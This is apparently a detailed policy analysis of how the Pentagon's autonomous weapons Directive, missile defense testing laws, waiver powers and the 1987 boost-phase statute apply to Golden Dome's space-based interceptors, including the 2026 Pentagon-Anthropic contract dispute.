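The list for the second review leaves out the limits on time and area and the risk to non-targets, although flight data on both should exist by then. Reviewers can still ask about them because the Directive's general policy requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon keeps its engagements within the intended limits.

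Testing plans must meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". An interceptor that might hit a Russian space rocket in a crisis therefore needs far more testing than a gun that might waste a burst of shells.

### Evidence on time and area

Geographic limits on a space-based interceptor have to apply to where the missile was launched and where the collision would happen, because the interceptor itself is always circling the Earth and limiting its own location would achieve little. The program could test these limits by feeding the software launches from just inside and just outside the permitted zone. North Korea borders both China and Russia, so if sensors can misplace a launch by ten miles, a zone drawn right up to the border would let the interceptor fire at the wrong country's missile. Reviewers should expect a buffer at least as wide as the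 sensors' error.

The time limit is the end of the useful part of the missile's burn, about 285 seconds after launch for the Hwasong-15. If the interceptor can't arrive by then, the Directive requires it to terminate the engagement or get more input from an operator. Nobody can give useful input in the last few seconds, so the kill vehicle must be able to terminate the engagement by itself. The program would need to show that a late kill vehicle turns away and shuts off its seeker instead of searching for another target. It would also need to show this for cases where tracking data stops partway through the engagement, when a late arrival is most likely.

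### Evidence on the risk to non-targets

The non-targets include civilian rockets, crewed spacecraft, other countries' satellites, and people on the ground where a warhead could land if it survives the collision and falls short. Under the Directive, reviewers judge the weapon's design together with its "concept of employment", the plan for using it.

Suppose the software mistakes one harmless launch in a thousand for an attack. With about 200 space launches a year, a constellation that was always set to fire automatically would shoot at a space rocket about once every five years. If commanders enabled automatic fire for only ten days a year, this would happen about once every 180 years, assuming those were ordinary days. But commanders would choose days of high tension, when other countries might be testing missiles or moving launches forward, so the real risk would be higher.

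By a standard statistical rule, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the software meets even the one-in-a-thousand rate. At 200 launches a year, that would take 15 years. The program could get there sooner by replaying decades of recorded launches through the software. It could also run the software in the background for years, with firing disabled, and count how often it would have chosen wrongly. But recorded launches don't include rockets that haven't been built yet, and private companies introduce new ones every year.

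The evidence on risk to people on the ground would be calculations of where a surviving warhead would land for each possible intercept time. The item on non-targets requires the design and plan to account for risks "consistent with commander and operator intent", so a commander may accept some danger to one place to protect another. The reviewers would at least have to see which places would be endangered and which protected.

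### Countermeasures and rapid reprogramming

The Directive tells testers to assume "adaptive adversaries". Against a boost-phase defense, an enemy could launch cheap rockets that look like long-range missiles to draw off the interceptors. Its real missiles could weave while their motors burned. It could jam the links, feed false tracks into the network, or destroy a few satellites to open a gap to launch through. A target that flies a known path on a scheduled day is a poor test of any of this, and the prize competition's second milestone involves no target. Almost all the evidence on countermeasures will therefore have to come from simulations that include real seekers and processors, exercises in which one team plays the enemy, and a small number of live intercepts.

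Before fielding, tests must also show that the department can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The Patriot missile defense system shows why speed matters. Its software had a timing error that grew the longer a battery ran. On February 25, 1991, the error caused a battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to miss an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. The Army had already written a correction, but it didn't reach Dhahran until the next day.

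An orbiting constellation has some advantages over a battery in the desert, since controllers could radio a correction to every satellite. But they would need to authenticate it, confirm that thousands of satellites had installed it, and decide what to do with those that hadn't. For some hours, the constellation might be running two software versions that would attack different launches. A timed trial on satellites in orbit would be good evidence, and much better than a trial on one satellite in a laboratory. It would measure the time from the discovery of a fault to the last confirmed installation, and include a way to return to the old version if the new one is worse.

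### Crews, safeguards and legal review

At the first review, officials would check the design for means of control, such as a veto or an abort link. By the second, the program has to demonstrate that people can use them. Given the Patriot accidents, the obvious test is to surprise a crew with a harmless launch during a long, quiet shift and see whether they stop the engagement. The demonstration also has to cover rules of engagement that are "applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable", so officials would need at least a draft of the conditions for automatic fire before approving fielding.

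The safeguards against failure and tampering need unusual care because nobody can physically inspect an interceptor in orbit. The Directive also requires a system for detecting changes in the environment, the data inputs or the way commanders use the weapon. For an interceptor, such changes would include a new spaceport, a new type of civilian rocket, or a software update that alters the tracks sent by the warning satellites.

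A system that includes AI must also meet the AI principles, which require, among other things, methods that staff can audit and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An interceptor that selected targets by fixed, hand-written rules might avoid these requirements, but it would still be an autonomous weapon and would have to meet all the others.

Lawyers have to review the weapon whether or not it needs senior review. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is unlikely to be a serious obstacle, because it bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit but not conventional interceptors. The Directive requires legal reviews to cover domestic law as well, which should include the 1987 statute on boost-phase defense.

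### Which changes would require a new review

The Department of Defense requires both reviews again for a modified version of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

Golden Dome's published plans include several changes that could meet this test. If reviewers approved an interceptor only for the program's current priority, defense against a decapitation strike or a rogue nation, modifying it to defend against a large Russian attack would probably require a new review. Adapting a boost-phase interceptor to hit warheads in midcourse would probably require one too, because the target and environment are different. Breaking Defense reported that the Space Force asked industry for midcourse prototypes in December 2025, less than two weeks after making awards for boost-phase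 ones.

Software changes are harder to judge. A patch that steadies the kill vehicle's steering wouldn't normally count as a substantial change. Retraining the software that distinguishes attacks from space launches might, because it could change what the constellation shoots at without visibly changing the satellites. Buying more satellites isn't a listed trigger for review, even though going from 200 interceptors to 2,000 would change how many engagements one crew has to supervise.

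The rule also applies only to *modified* weapons, so if an enemy fields a convincing decoy and the Space Force changes nothing, the interceptor's old approval seems to remain valid. The Directive's monitoring requirement should lead to more testing in that case, but not to another decision by the three officials. Fifty small updates over five years could also avoid their review if no single update was substantial, even though together they might produce a very different weapon. The Directive doesn't name anyone to decide what "substantially" means, so the program office would presumably make the initial decision.

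Reviewers can limit this problem by approving something narrow. An approval for "defense against ballistic missiles" would cover almost any later version. If they approved a particular version of the target-selection software for use against launches from North Korea, most important changes would need another review. But an interceptor that needed two reviews for every new classifier could fall behind an enemy who changed decoys every few months. As a compromise, reviewers could decide in advance how much the software's choices on a fixed set of recorded launches may change before the program needs another review.

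After the first round of operational testing, any change, even a smaller one, must be tested to check that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. If a change affects the "state transition matrix", which sets out how a system can move from one operating state to another, the Directive allows the test office to order a new test of the whole system. An interceptor might have states for standby, for firing only at targets an operator selects, and for automatic fire. Adding a direct path from standby to automatic fire would change the matrix, and Patriot's F/A-18 accident happened at this kind of transition.

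### What binds an interceptor without senior review

An exempt interceptor, or one whose operators select every target, must still meet the Directive's basic standards. The Secretary of the Air Force, whose department includes the Space Force, is mainly responsible for ensuring that it does.

The design must allow appropriate levels of human judgment and keep engagements within the intended time and area. The controls must show operators what the system is doing and which actions it will take by itself. The service must certify that it has trained operators in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, and revisit that training periodically. The service must also arrange a legal review of any plan to buy or modify the weapon.

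Testing is the most demanding of these duties. Section 3 of the Directive applies "regardless of the acquisition pathway" and whether or not the Pentagon's central test office oversees the program. It requires realistic tests of hardware and software, repeated cyber testing, and analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behavior nobody designed that arises from the parts working together. For example, two satellites in a constellation might each leave the same missile to the other, or ten might fire at it. If the interceptor uses AI, tests must also confirm, with or without senior review, that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data.

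The exemption therefore changes the rules for the weapon less than one might expect. It does let the program avoid a decision by three officials who don't run it and have no schedule to protect. The Vice Chairman might ask whether a supposed local defense could start a war. The policy under secretary might consider how Moscow would react to a mistaken shot. A program office can ask the same questions, but it has good reason to prefer answers that don't delay the program.

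The program also needs a written determination that an exemption applies. This holds even if the program claims its weapon is semi-autonomous, so an interceptor that fires only at missiles an operator has picked should still have one. Officials should write it before formal development and again before fielding, whatever acquisition pathway they use. The Directive doesn't specify who signs the determination or require anyone outside the program to agree with it. It also doesn't specify how much reasoning the document must contain, so a single sentence might be enough. A useful determination for an interceptor would identify the exemption, the mode of operation it covers and the place the weapon defends, so that a later official could tell when the determination no longer covered the weapon.

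### The law on testing missile defenses before deployment

In December 2014, Congress separately barred the Secretary of Defense from deploying certain missile defenses, or making a final decision to produce them, without sufficient and realistic testing (section 1662 of Public Law 113-291). The Pentagon had begun putting an upgraded kill vehicle for the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system in silos years before the vehicle first hit a target in June 2014.

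Congress repealed section 1662 on December 23, 2024, and in the same act put similar provisions into permanent law as section 5536 of title 10. PolicyRisk's *Testing and Assessment of Missile Defense Systems Prior to Production and Deployment* shows section 5536 in force as of September 22, 2026.

Under the U.S. Code, test results must show a "high probability" that the system will work in operation and can accomplish its mission. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, must also assess the testing for the Secretary and send Congress's defense committees a written summary. The law doesn't require a favorable assessment, so if the Director reported that the tests were inadequate, the Secretary could disagree and go ahead.

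The law almost certainly applies to Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors. It covers any "new or substantially upgraded interceptor or weapon system of the ballistic missile defense system". The restriction applies to the Secretary whichever part of the department builds the weapon, even though this phrase traditionally described the Missile Defense Agency's programs and the Space Force is buying the interceptors. The 2017 act also described a space-based intercept layer as an addition to the ballistic missile defense system, so Congress has already used the phrase for this kind of weapon. The 2027 flight tests can go ahead without meeting the standard, because they involve neither a final production decision nor an operational deployment. Putting the 50 leftover prototypes on alert would be an operational deployment, so they would have to meet it.

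A clause near the end of section 5536 makes the restriction much weaker. It says that nothing in the section may be read to "diminish the authority of the Secretary of Defense to deploy" a missile defense on the date the Secretary considers appropriate. Read literally, this lets the Secretary deploy an interceptor that has failed its tests. A narrower reading would let the Secretary choose the date only after the testing conditions are met, which would give the main rule some effect. The literal reading fits the words better, and a Secretary who wanted to deploy quickly would probably adopt it. But the clause mentions only deployment, so even on the literal reading the Secretary can't make a final production decision without the tests, and the Director must still inform Congress.

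Two general testing laws add to this. The first bars major programs from going beyond low-rate production until they complete initial operational testing. Congress extended it in 2017 to elements of the ballistic missile defense system, according to CounselStack's *10 U.S.C. · Chapter 307*. That testing can't rely only on computer modeling or simulation, according to FedLexGraph's *Chapter 307*, so at least some interceptors would have to fly in realistic conditions. The second law requires realistic lethality testing before a missile program leaves low-rate production, according to the U.S. Code. If an orbiting interceptor counts as a missile, testers would have to examine what a collision does to the target, which for boost-phase defense should include whether the warhead survives.

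None of these laws is about autonomy. Tests could prove that an interceptor reliably hits boosting missiles and still provide little evidence of how often it would choose the wrong rocket. The Director could and probably should treat such mistakes as a failure to be "operationally effective", but section 5536 doesn't mention unintended engagements.

### Cuts to the operational test office

The Directive and the testing laws both rely on the operational test office, which has lost much of its staff since 2025. Under the Directive, the office sets standards for operational testing of autonomous weapons and evaluates the ones it oversees. It also directs further testing after changes and has a representative on the working group.

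On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink. It then had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant functions that no law required, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The order also ended the office's contractor support.

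The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures for authorized civilian positions add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. In space and strategic warfare, the area closest to orbiting interceptors, positions fell from 14 to 3 and then recovered to 9. (A letter to Hegseth from two members of Congress, which the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published, gives a higher starting figure of 126.)

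The auditors found that the reorganization had streamlined some of the office's work but left the remaining staff with more programs than they could handle, some in fields they didn't know. The lost expertise included electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). That gap would make it harder to review a weapon whose links an enemy will try to jam. GAO also reported that staff lost access to test data for about two months and had less secure space for classified work. Much of the evidence on an interceptor's software and countermeasures would presumably be classified.

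The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had ended or merged with others, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee some of the rest. Golden Dome was a recent addition to the list when the cuts began. Albon reported that several unnamed sources considered the decision to add it the "final provocation" for the department's leaders, a motive that Hegseth's order didn't mention. The department hasn't made clear publicly whether Golden Dome is still on the list.

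Because the interceptors are prototypes, the office could be less likely to oversee them. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the Pentagon's main fast-track pathway, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its staff told GAO that the services might use such pathways to avoid operational testing, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programs. An interceptor taken off the oversight list would still be subject to section 5536, which requires the Director to assess every new interceptor before deployment. But the Director does so "based on the available test data", and an office that hadn't approved the test plan or watched the tests would have to rely largely on data that the program chose to collect.

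Congress has tried to protect the office. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the next budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same article reports that a Senate committee's draft of the following year's act would also make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies.

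Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. The letter to Hegseth asked the department to restore them and explain what risks it was accepting in space and missile defense by reducing oversight. If the Director concludes that an orbiting interceptor isn't ready, the defense committees should receive a written summary, but section 5536 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

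## Who can waive or rewrite the Directive, and what its record shows

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review for an interceptor, and the Pentagon can rewrite the Directive without a vote in Congress. The Deputy Secretary also supervises the general in charge of Golden Dome.

### The waiver

Four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". They are the under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, and for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Directive doesn't define urgent military need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require written reasons. An official can request a waiver without the agreement of the other three. The flow chart doesn't show the waiver.

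These four officials also conduct the reviews, where one refusal is enough to block a program. If the policy under secretary were about to stop the Space Force from fielding an interceptor, the under secretary for research, who has no vote at that stage, could ask the Deputy Secretary to cancel the review. That one request would be enough to get around the refusal if the Deputy Secretary agreed.

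A waiver removes only the need for senior approval and the section with the reviewers' checklists. The duty to design for appropriate human judgment, the testing rules and the duty to arrange a legal review are elsewhere in the Directive and would still apply. So would the testing laws and the 1987 statute, because a Pentagon directive can't authorize anyone to waive an act of Congress. An interceptor with a waiver would be in much the same position as an exempt one, but it might leave less of a written record, since the Directive calls for a written determination only when a program relies on an exemption.

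A waiver is easiest to justify in a sudden emergency. If 50 prototype interceptors were in orbit when North Korea moved a missile to its launch pad, reviewers might have two days to do work that normally takes months. A waiver would then be reasonable, although officials could have foreseen the situation and reviewed the prototypes before launching them.

A waiver is harder to justify on grounds of schedule. Golden Dome's first stage is due by 2028, but a deadline isn't a military need. A sensible reading of "urgent" requires some change, such as a war or new intelligence, that leaves too little time for a review. An official might argue instead that the need is always urgent because Russian and Chinese missiles exist today and the country can't stop a large attack, but then any missile defense could get a waiver at any time. The Deputy Secretary decides which reading to use.

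Because waivers don't expire, a constellation that commanders put on alert for a three-week crisis could stay on alert for years. The Deputy Secretary could prevent this by limiting the waiver to 30 days and ordering a full review afterward.

### Golden Dome's reporting line

Guetlein reports directly to the Deputy Secretary, Steve Feinberg. The Department of War's *General Guetlein to Lead the Office of Golden Dome for America* announced this in July 2025, after the Senate confirmed him as the program's manager. ("Department of War" is the administration's secondary name for the Defense Department.) An undated official biography, U.S. Space Force's *General Michael A. Guetlein*, gives the same reporting line. Sherman (2025), in *Guetlein given direct line to deputy secretary*, called the reporting line "unusually direct". At an April 2026 hearing, a senator told Guetlein that he had "extraordinary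 authorities" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

There is a good reason for this arrangement, since Golden Dome uses weapons and sensors from several services and a manager inside one of them would have trouble directing the others. But it also means that Feinberg is responsible for getting Golden Dome built and can decide whether its weapons skip senior review. If a review threatened to delay the interceptors, the request for a waiver would go to Feinberg, whose own program would be late.

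The requirement that someone else request the waiver is a partial safeguard. Neither Guetlein nor the Space Force can request it, but a request from any one of four officials is enough. The Vice Chairman is more independent than the other three, who are under secretaries and rank below Feinberg. Feinberg could let one of them know that he would welcome a request.

None of this shows that Feinberg would misuse the waiver. Any deputy secretary has a stake in every large program, so the conflict of interest isn't unique to Golden Dome. Feinberg would also take much of the blame if an interceptor he had excused from review hit a Russian space rocket. But most programs have several layers of officials between the manager and the person who can grant a waiver, and Golden Dome has none. Secretary Hegseth could reduce the conflict by deciding any Golden Dome waiver himself, which wouldn't require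 changing the Directive.

The reporting line also makes it less clear who must submit Golden Dome's weapons for review. The Directive gives that duty to the secretaries of the military departments, the head of Special Operations Command, and the directors of defense agencies and field activities. The Secretary of the Air Force would therefore submit interceptors that the Space Force buys. Guetlein's office, which is responsible for the command-and-control software that may choose the targets, doesn't obviously belong to any of these organizations. The Directive applies to every part of the Pentagon, including this office, but it doesn't clearly make anyone there responsible for requesting a review.

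### The power to rewrite the Directive

Rewriting the Directive is a broader power than waiving part of it. A revision needs no urgent military need, can change any provision, and applies to every later weapon. The Pentagon reissued the 2012 version in 2017 without substantive change, according to Human Rights Watch, and then revised it in 2023. Congress voted on neither. (The Pentagon has to notify Congress of changes, but Congress can't block them without passing a law.)

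Deputy secretaries approved both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the Directive. If the department follows that practice again, Deputy Secretary Feinberg will approve the rules for senior review while supervising a program that may need that review.

In the June 5 memorandum, President Trump ordered an update to the Directive by September 3, but the department has not published one. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a version that it hasn't released. Until a new version takes effect, the 2023 text governs the interceptors. The White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum by the same date, so some policy affecting the interceptors could be secret even if the revised Directive is public.

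The memorandum's instructions could support either a looser or a stricter Directive. They call for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials who want to move quickly might treat senior review as such a barrier. They also require AI systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A strict reading of that phrase would support requiring a way to abort an interceptor in flight, while a looser reading would only require that controllers be able to switch off the constellation after its first mistake.

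Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might deliberately cause such accidents to turn allies against the United States (Gallego 2026). In orbit, an enemy might similarly try to lure an interceptor into hitting a third country's rocket. Gallego asked for answers by June 26 and had received none when NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* appeared, about a week after the letter. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, raised the opposite problem, telling NOTUS that an AI policy may be out of date six months after officials write it.

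The memorandum orders annual reviews in response to Rounds's concern. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the Directive has never had a fixed revision cycle. Golden Dome's second stage runs to 2035, so the Pentagon could revisit the rules about nine times before the interceptors are finished. An interceptor might receive approval for formal development under one version of the Directive and come up for fielding under another. Annual reviews would let officials correct a definition that didn't fit orbiting weapons, but would also let them remove a requirement that had become inconvenient.

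Small edits could have large effects on an interceptor that selects its own targets, as the examples in this table show.

| Possible edit | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Delete "for local defense" | Makes it easier to exempt a supervised defense of bases across the country, though cities still aren't installations |
| Add US territory to the places that exempt weapons may defend | Exempts the interceptor if operators can stop an engagement in time |
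| Let a launch site and a time window define a specific target group | Could make some advance authorizations semi-autonomous, with no senior review |
| Let each military service approve its own weapons | Keeps the checklists but removes the officials outside the service |
| Treat sensors, software and interceptors as one weapon system | Makes it harder to avoid review by classifying each part separately |

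The first four edits would loosen the rules, and the last would tighten them. CSIS's proposal is close to the last edit and would treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system in its own right.

### What the record of reviews shows

The clearest public evidence about senior review is from 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to Human Rights Watch. The Congressional Research Service found the same year that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and said this was because the United States wasn't known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. The spokesperson's statement is stronger evidence because it came from the department that runs the reviews, while the Congressional Research Service was describing what was publicly known.

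By 2023, officials had stopped saying whether any weapon had gone through a review. When asked at the January briefing for advocacy groups, an official declined to discuss individual systems. That September, a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop a similar answer, reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), and added that the department is "always evaluating potential systems" to see which reviews they need. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have publicly confirmed a completed review since.

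The change from answering "none" to refusing to answer doesn't show that a review took place between 2019 and 2023. Officials may have gone quiet because the number was no longer zero, but a new spokesperson or a stricter secrecy rule would explain the change just as well. The department refuses to discuss any particular weapon, so one would expect it to refuse whether it has reviewed no weapons or ten.

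Even the zero in 2019 has several possible explanations:

- The Pentagon may have had no weapon that needed review, because the autonomous ones, such as Patriot, were exempt.
- Program managers may have kept people selecting the targets in order to avoid the review, in which case the Directive was influencing designs without anyone using its main procedure.
- Program offices may have read the exemptions too generously.

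The spokesperson's word "required" fits all three. It shows that nobody had concluded that a weapon needed senior review, but not whether any weapon did need it.

For space-based interceptors, the lack of any announced review is even less informative. The program has probably not reached formal development, so there would be nothing to announce even if officials were following the Directive. The absence would be more informative once the Space Force had signed a production contract or put interceptors on alert. By then, officials should have approved the weapon, waived its review or written down why it was exempt, though the record of that decision could be classified.

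The Pentagon could disclose more without naming any weapon. It could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers each year. The usual objection is that a count can reveal secrets when the numbers are small, since a change from zero to one tells an adversary that a new kind of weapon exists. That is a fair concern about a secret program, but the government has announced the interceptors and holds a public competition to build them. Confirming that they will go to senior review would reveal little about how they work. (Congress has required some reporting of its own, so a few lawmakers may know more than the public does.)

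### Whether the Directive is a serious constraint

Human Rights Watch calls the Directive "an inadequate response" to the risks of autonomous weapons, mainly because it doesn't prohibit any of them. The group wants to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate the rest. The ban on targeting people wouldn't affect an interceptor, which attacks equipment. The ban on weapons without meaningful human control might, if the interceptor relied on advance authorization and nobody could stop it. An interceptor that operators could abort in flight would probably remain legal under the group's proposal.

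A supporter of the Directive could answer that a flat ban might prohibit an automatic defense when it was most needed. Hawley's case for near-autonomy against the opening salvo of a nuclear war is a strong reason not to ban automatic interceptors altogether, but it gives little reason to let them fire automatically at a single unexplained launch. The Directive doesn't distinguish between an opening salvo and a single launch.

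Human Rights Watch also objects to the 2023 change in the definition of an unintended engagement. The earlier definition covered a use of force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that weren't the intended targets, while the current one covers force used "against" them. The group worries that this leaves out accidental harm from an attack on the right target. A boost-phase intercept could cause that kind of harm if the interceptor hit the right missile but the warhead fell on an allied country. The definition still includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so testers would have to consider a falling warhead under either wording. A Pentagon official told the group that the change was meant to broaden the definition.

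Human Rights Watch similarly criticizes the removal of the word "control". The 2012 version warned of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which for an interceptor would mean someone hacking the satellite. The 2023 version refers instead to such parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which covers hacking at least as well, so this criticism is weak for interceptors. The criticisms of the waiver and of secrecy are much stronger, given Feinberg's two roles and the thin public record.

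Scharre, who worked on the 2012 version of the Directive, and Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, consider the process it sets out demanding. The two rounds of senior review give that view some support. Some people in the Pentagon found the rewrite intimidating at first. Breaking Defense reported that the Directive grew from 15 pages to 24, although the experts the publication consulted thought the additions mostly made the process easier to follow.

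No weapon had gone through the Directive's demanding review process by early 2019, so the process had not directly constrained any. Supporters could argue that it also works by deterrence. If program managers keep people in charge of selecting targets to avoid the paperwork, the number of reviews is a poor measure of the Directive's influence. This is plausible for many weapons but less so for boost-phase interceptors, because the short burn makes automatic fire attractive, the president wants the program, and a waiver is readily available.

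Horowitz also told NOTUS that he isn't especially worried about the coming revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that work, since an unreliable one can kill their own troops. But an orbiting interceptor may never fire in war, so an unreliable one could stay on alert for years before anyone noticed. For Horowitz's trust to be justified, the military would also have to care as much about recognizing space launches as about hitting missiles. An interceptor that hits nine missiles out of ten would please a commander who fears a missile attack, but it could still be bad at recognizing a space launch. Horowitz doesn't think trust is enough in every respect, and told NOTUS that Congress could pass a law making humans central to decisions about force.

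Some critics of autonomous weapons worry much less about their use in the air than on the ground. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place, and Ramos authorized the platoon to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos argues that machines shouldn't make such decisions in close combat, but accepts that they may work at high altitude and in other places with little clutter.

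This fits Horowitz's rule of thumb about cleaner environments. But less clutter makes it easier to tell what an object is, while the main uncertainty in boost-phase defense may be a rising rocket's purpose. Judging an unexpected launch requires the work that Ramos wants people to do, such as inferring intent and considering context. The story from Afghanistan shows that people can misjudge too, since a commander with several consistent sources and years of training still made the wrong decision.

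The Pentagon sometimes describes the Directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 an official told NOTUS that, under the Directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The Directive does not require this. The official may have used "in the loop" loosely to mean that someone is always responsible, but lawmakers who take the statement literally could wrongly believe that the Directive already requires a human in the loop for the interceptors.

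Other critics mainly want clearer terms. Just Security argues that the definitions need an update but not an overhaul, and notes that some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. An interceptor could easily become such a weapon, because its software might be able to choose targets from the first day, with only a procedure keeping an operator in charge. A clearer definition could require a technical lock on the automatic mode, so that a change in procedure alone couldn't make the weapon autonomous.

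Horowitz responds to calls for revision by saying that the 2023 version was written to adapt to new technology. Its general terms do avoid some problems. A list of approved functions for today's software could be obsolete before the first interceptor flew. A definition that covered the entire kill chain might include warning satellites that serve many other purposes, and reviewers would then have to consider a huge network every time one sensor changed. But the general terms have already created doubts about how the Directive applies to interceptors. Defining "local defense" and "activated" would settle two of them without tying the Directive to any particular technology.

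### AI contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over who sets the limits on military AI. On January 9, Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon rejected those limits on February 27 and took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

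Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier AI isn't reliable enough to run them.

The dispute included missile defense, and the two sides disagree about what was said. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that a senior Pentagon official had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to a defense official, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this and said the company had already agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense. On either account,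 Anthropic wasn't refusing to help with missile defense in general, and the disagreement was over whether the Pentagon would need to ask at the time.

If the defense official's account is right, the Pentagon had a legitimate concern, because nobody can telephone a supplier when a boost-phase engagement leaves 25 seconds to decide. The June memorandum addresses that concern by requiring the government to ensure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. For Golden Dome, this would rule out a contractor's off switch in the fire control software.

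The example is still somewhat artificial, because a general-purpose chatbot is a poor tool for guiding an interceptor compared with specialized software, which can calculate an intercept much faster and in ways that are easier to test. A model like Claude would be more useful for planning exercises or summarizing intelligence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

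Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls the rejection of Anthropic's limits "a clear sign" that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. This overstates the evidence, because the department could reasonably refuse to let a company decide how it uses its weapons and still enforce its own rules. But the dispute makes those rules more important, because if suppliers can't set limits, the only ones left are in law and in policies such as the Directive.

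A contract for "any lawful use" doesn't necessarily make the Directive binding, because the Directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon could break without breaking any law. A supplier that accepted those terms might have no contractual ground to object if the Space Force connected the supplier's software to an interceptor that had skipped a required review.

At least one supplier's contract cites the Directive. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon at about the time of the Anthropic dispute and published part of it. According to OpenAI, the agreement bars the department from using the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It cites the Directive by its date, January 25, 2023. OpenAI says the agreement refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later revision wouldn't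 loosen the limits.

The date matters because a contract that required only compliance with "department policy" would change whenever the Pentagon rewrote the policy. If a revised Directive exempted all homeland missile defense from senior review, a supplier whose contract had no fixed date would have to accept the exemption. OpenAI reads its own contract to mean that the 2023 standards would still apply to its models, but to enforce them the company would have to find out about a violation and be willing to confront a major customer over it.

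Even the fixed version would limit an interceptor only slightly. The clause applies where a law or policy requires human control, and the 2023 Directive requires appropriate human judgment but doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The Directive also allows its review to be waived, so if Feinberg waived review of an interceptor that used OpenAI's software, the Pentagon could argue that it had followed the Directive exactly.

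## The 1987 law on human decisions in boost-phase defense, and later acts of Congress

Section 224 of Public Law 100-180, the defense act of December 4, 1987, bars federal agencies from helping to develop a boost-phase missile defense that could open fire without an affirmative decision by a person. Congress passed the law 25 years before the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons, and it is probably still in force. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the Directive's senior review but can't waive the 1987 law.

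### The text and the debate behind it

Section 224 is one of several limits Congress placed on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). It applies to command and control systems for strategic defense against ballistic missiles in the boost phase or the post-boost phase, when a missile's upper stage releases its warheads. No federal agency may "plan for, fund, or otherwise support the development of" such a system if it would let the defense "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire except by affirmative human decision". A person at an "appropriate level of authority" must make that decision.

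The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* records Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urging President Reagan, in February 1987, to deploy the first phase of SDI as soon as possible. Congress was more cautious, and in the same act it capped SDI spending for fiscal 1988 at $3.621 billion, limited testing to what the program had described that April, and barred the Secretary of Defense from deploying any anti-ballistic missile system without a new law.

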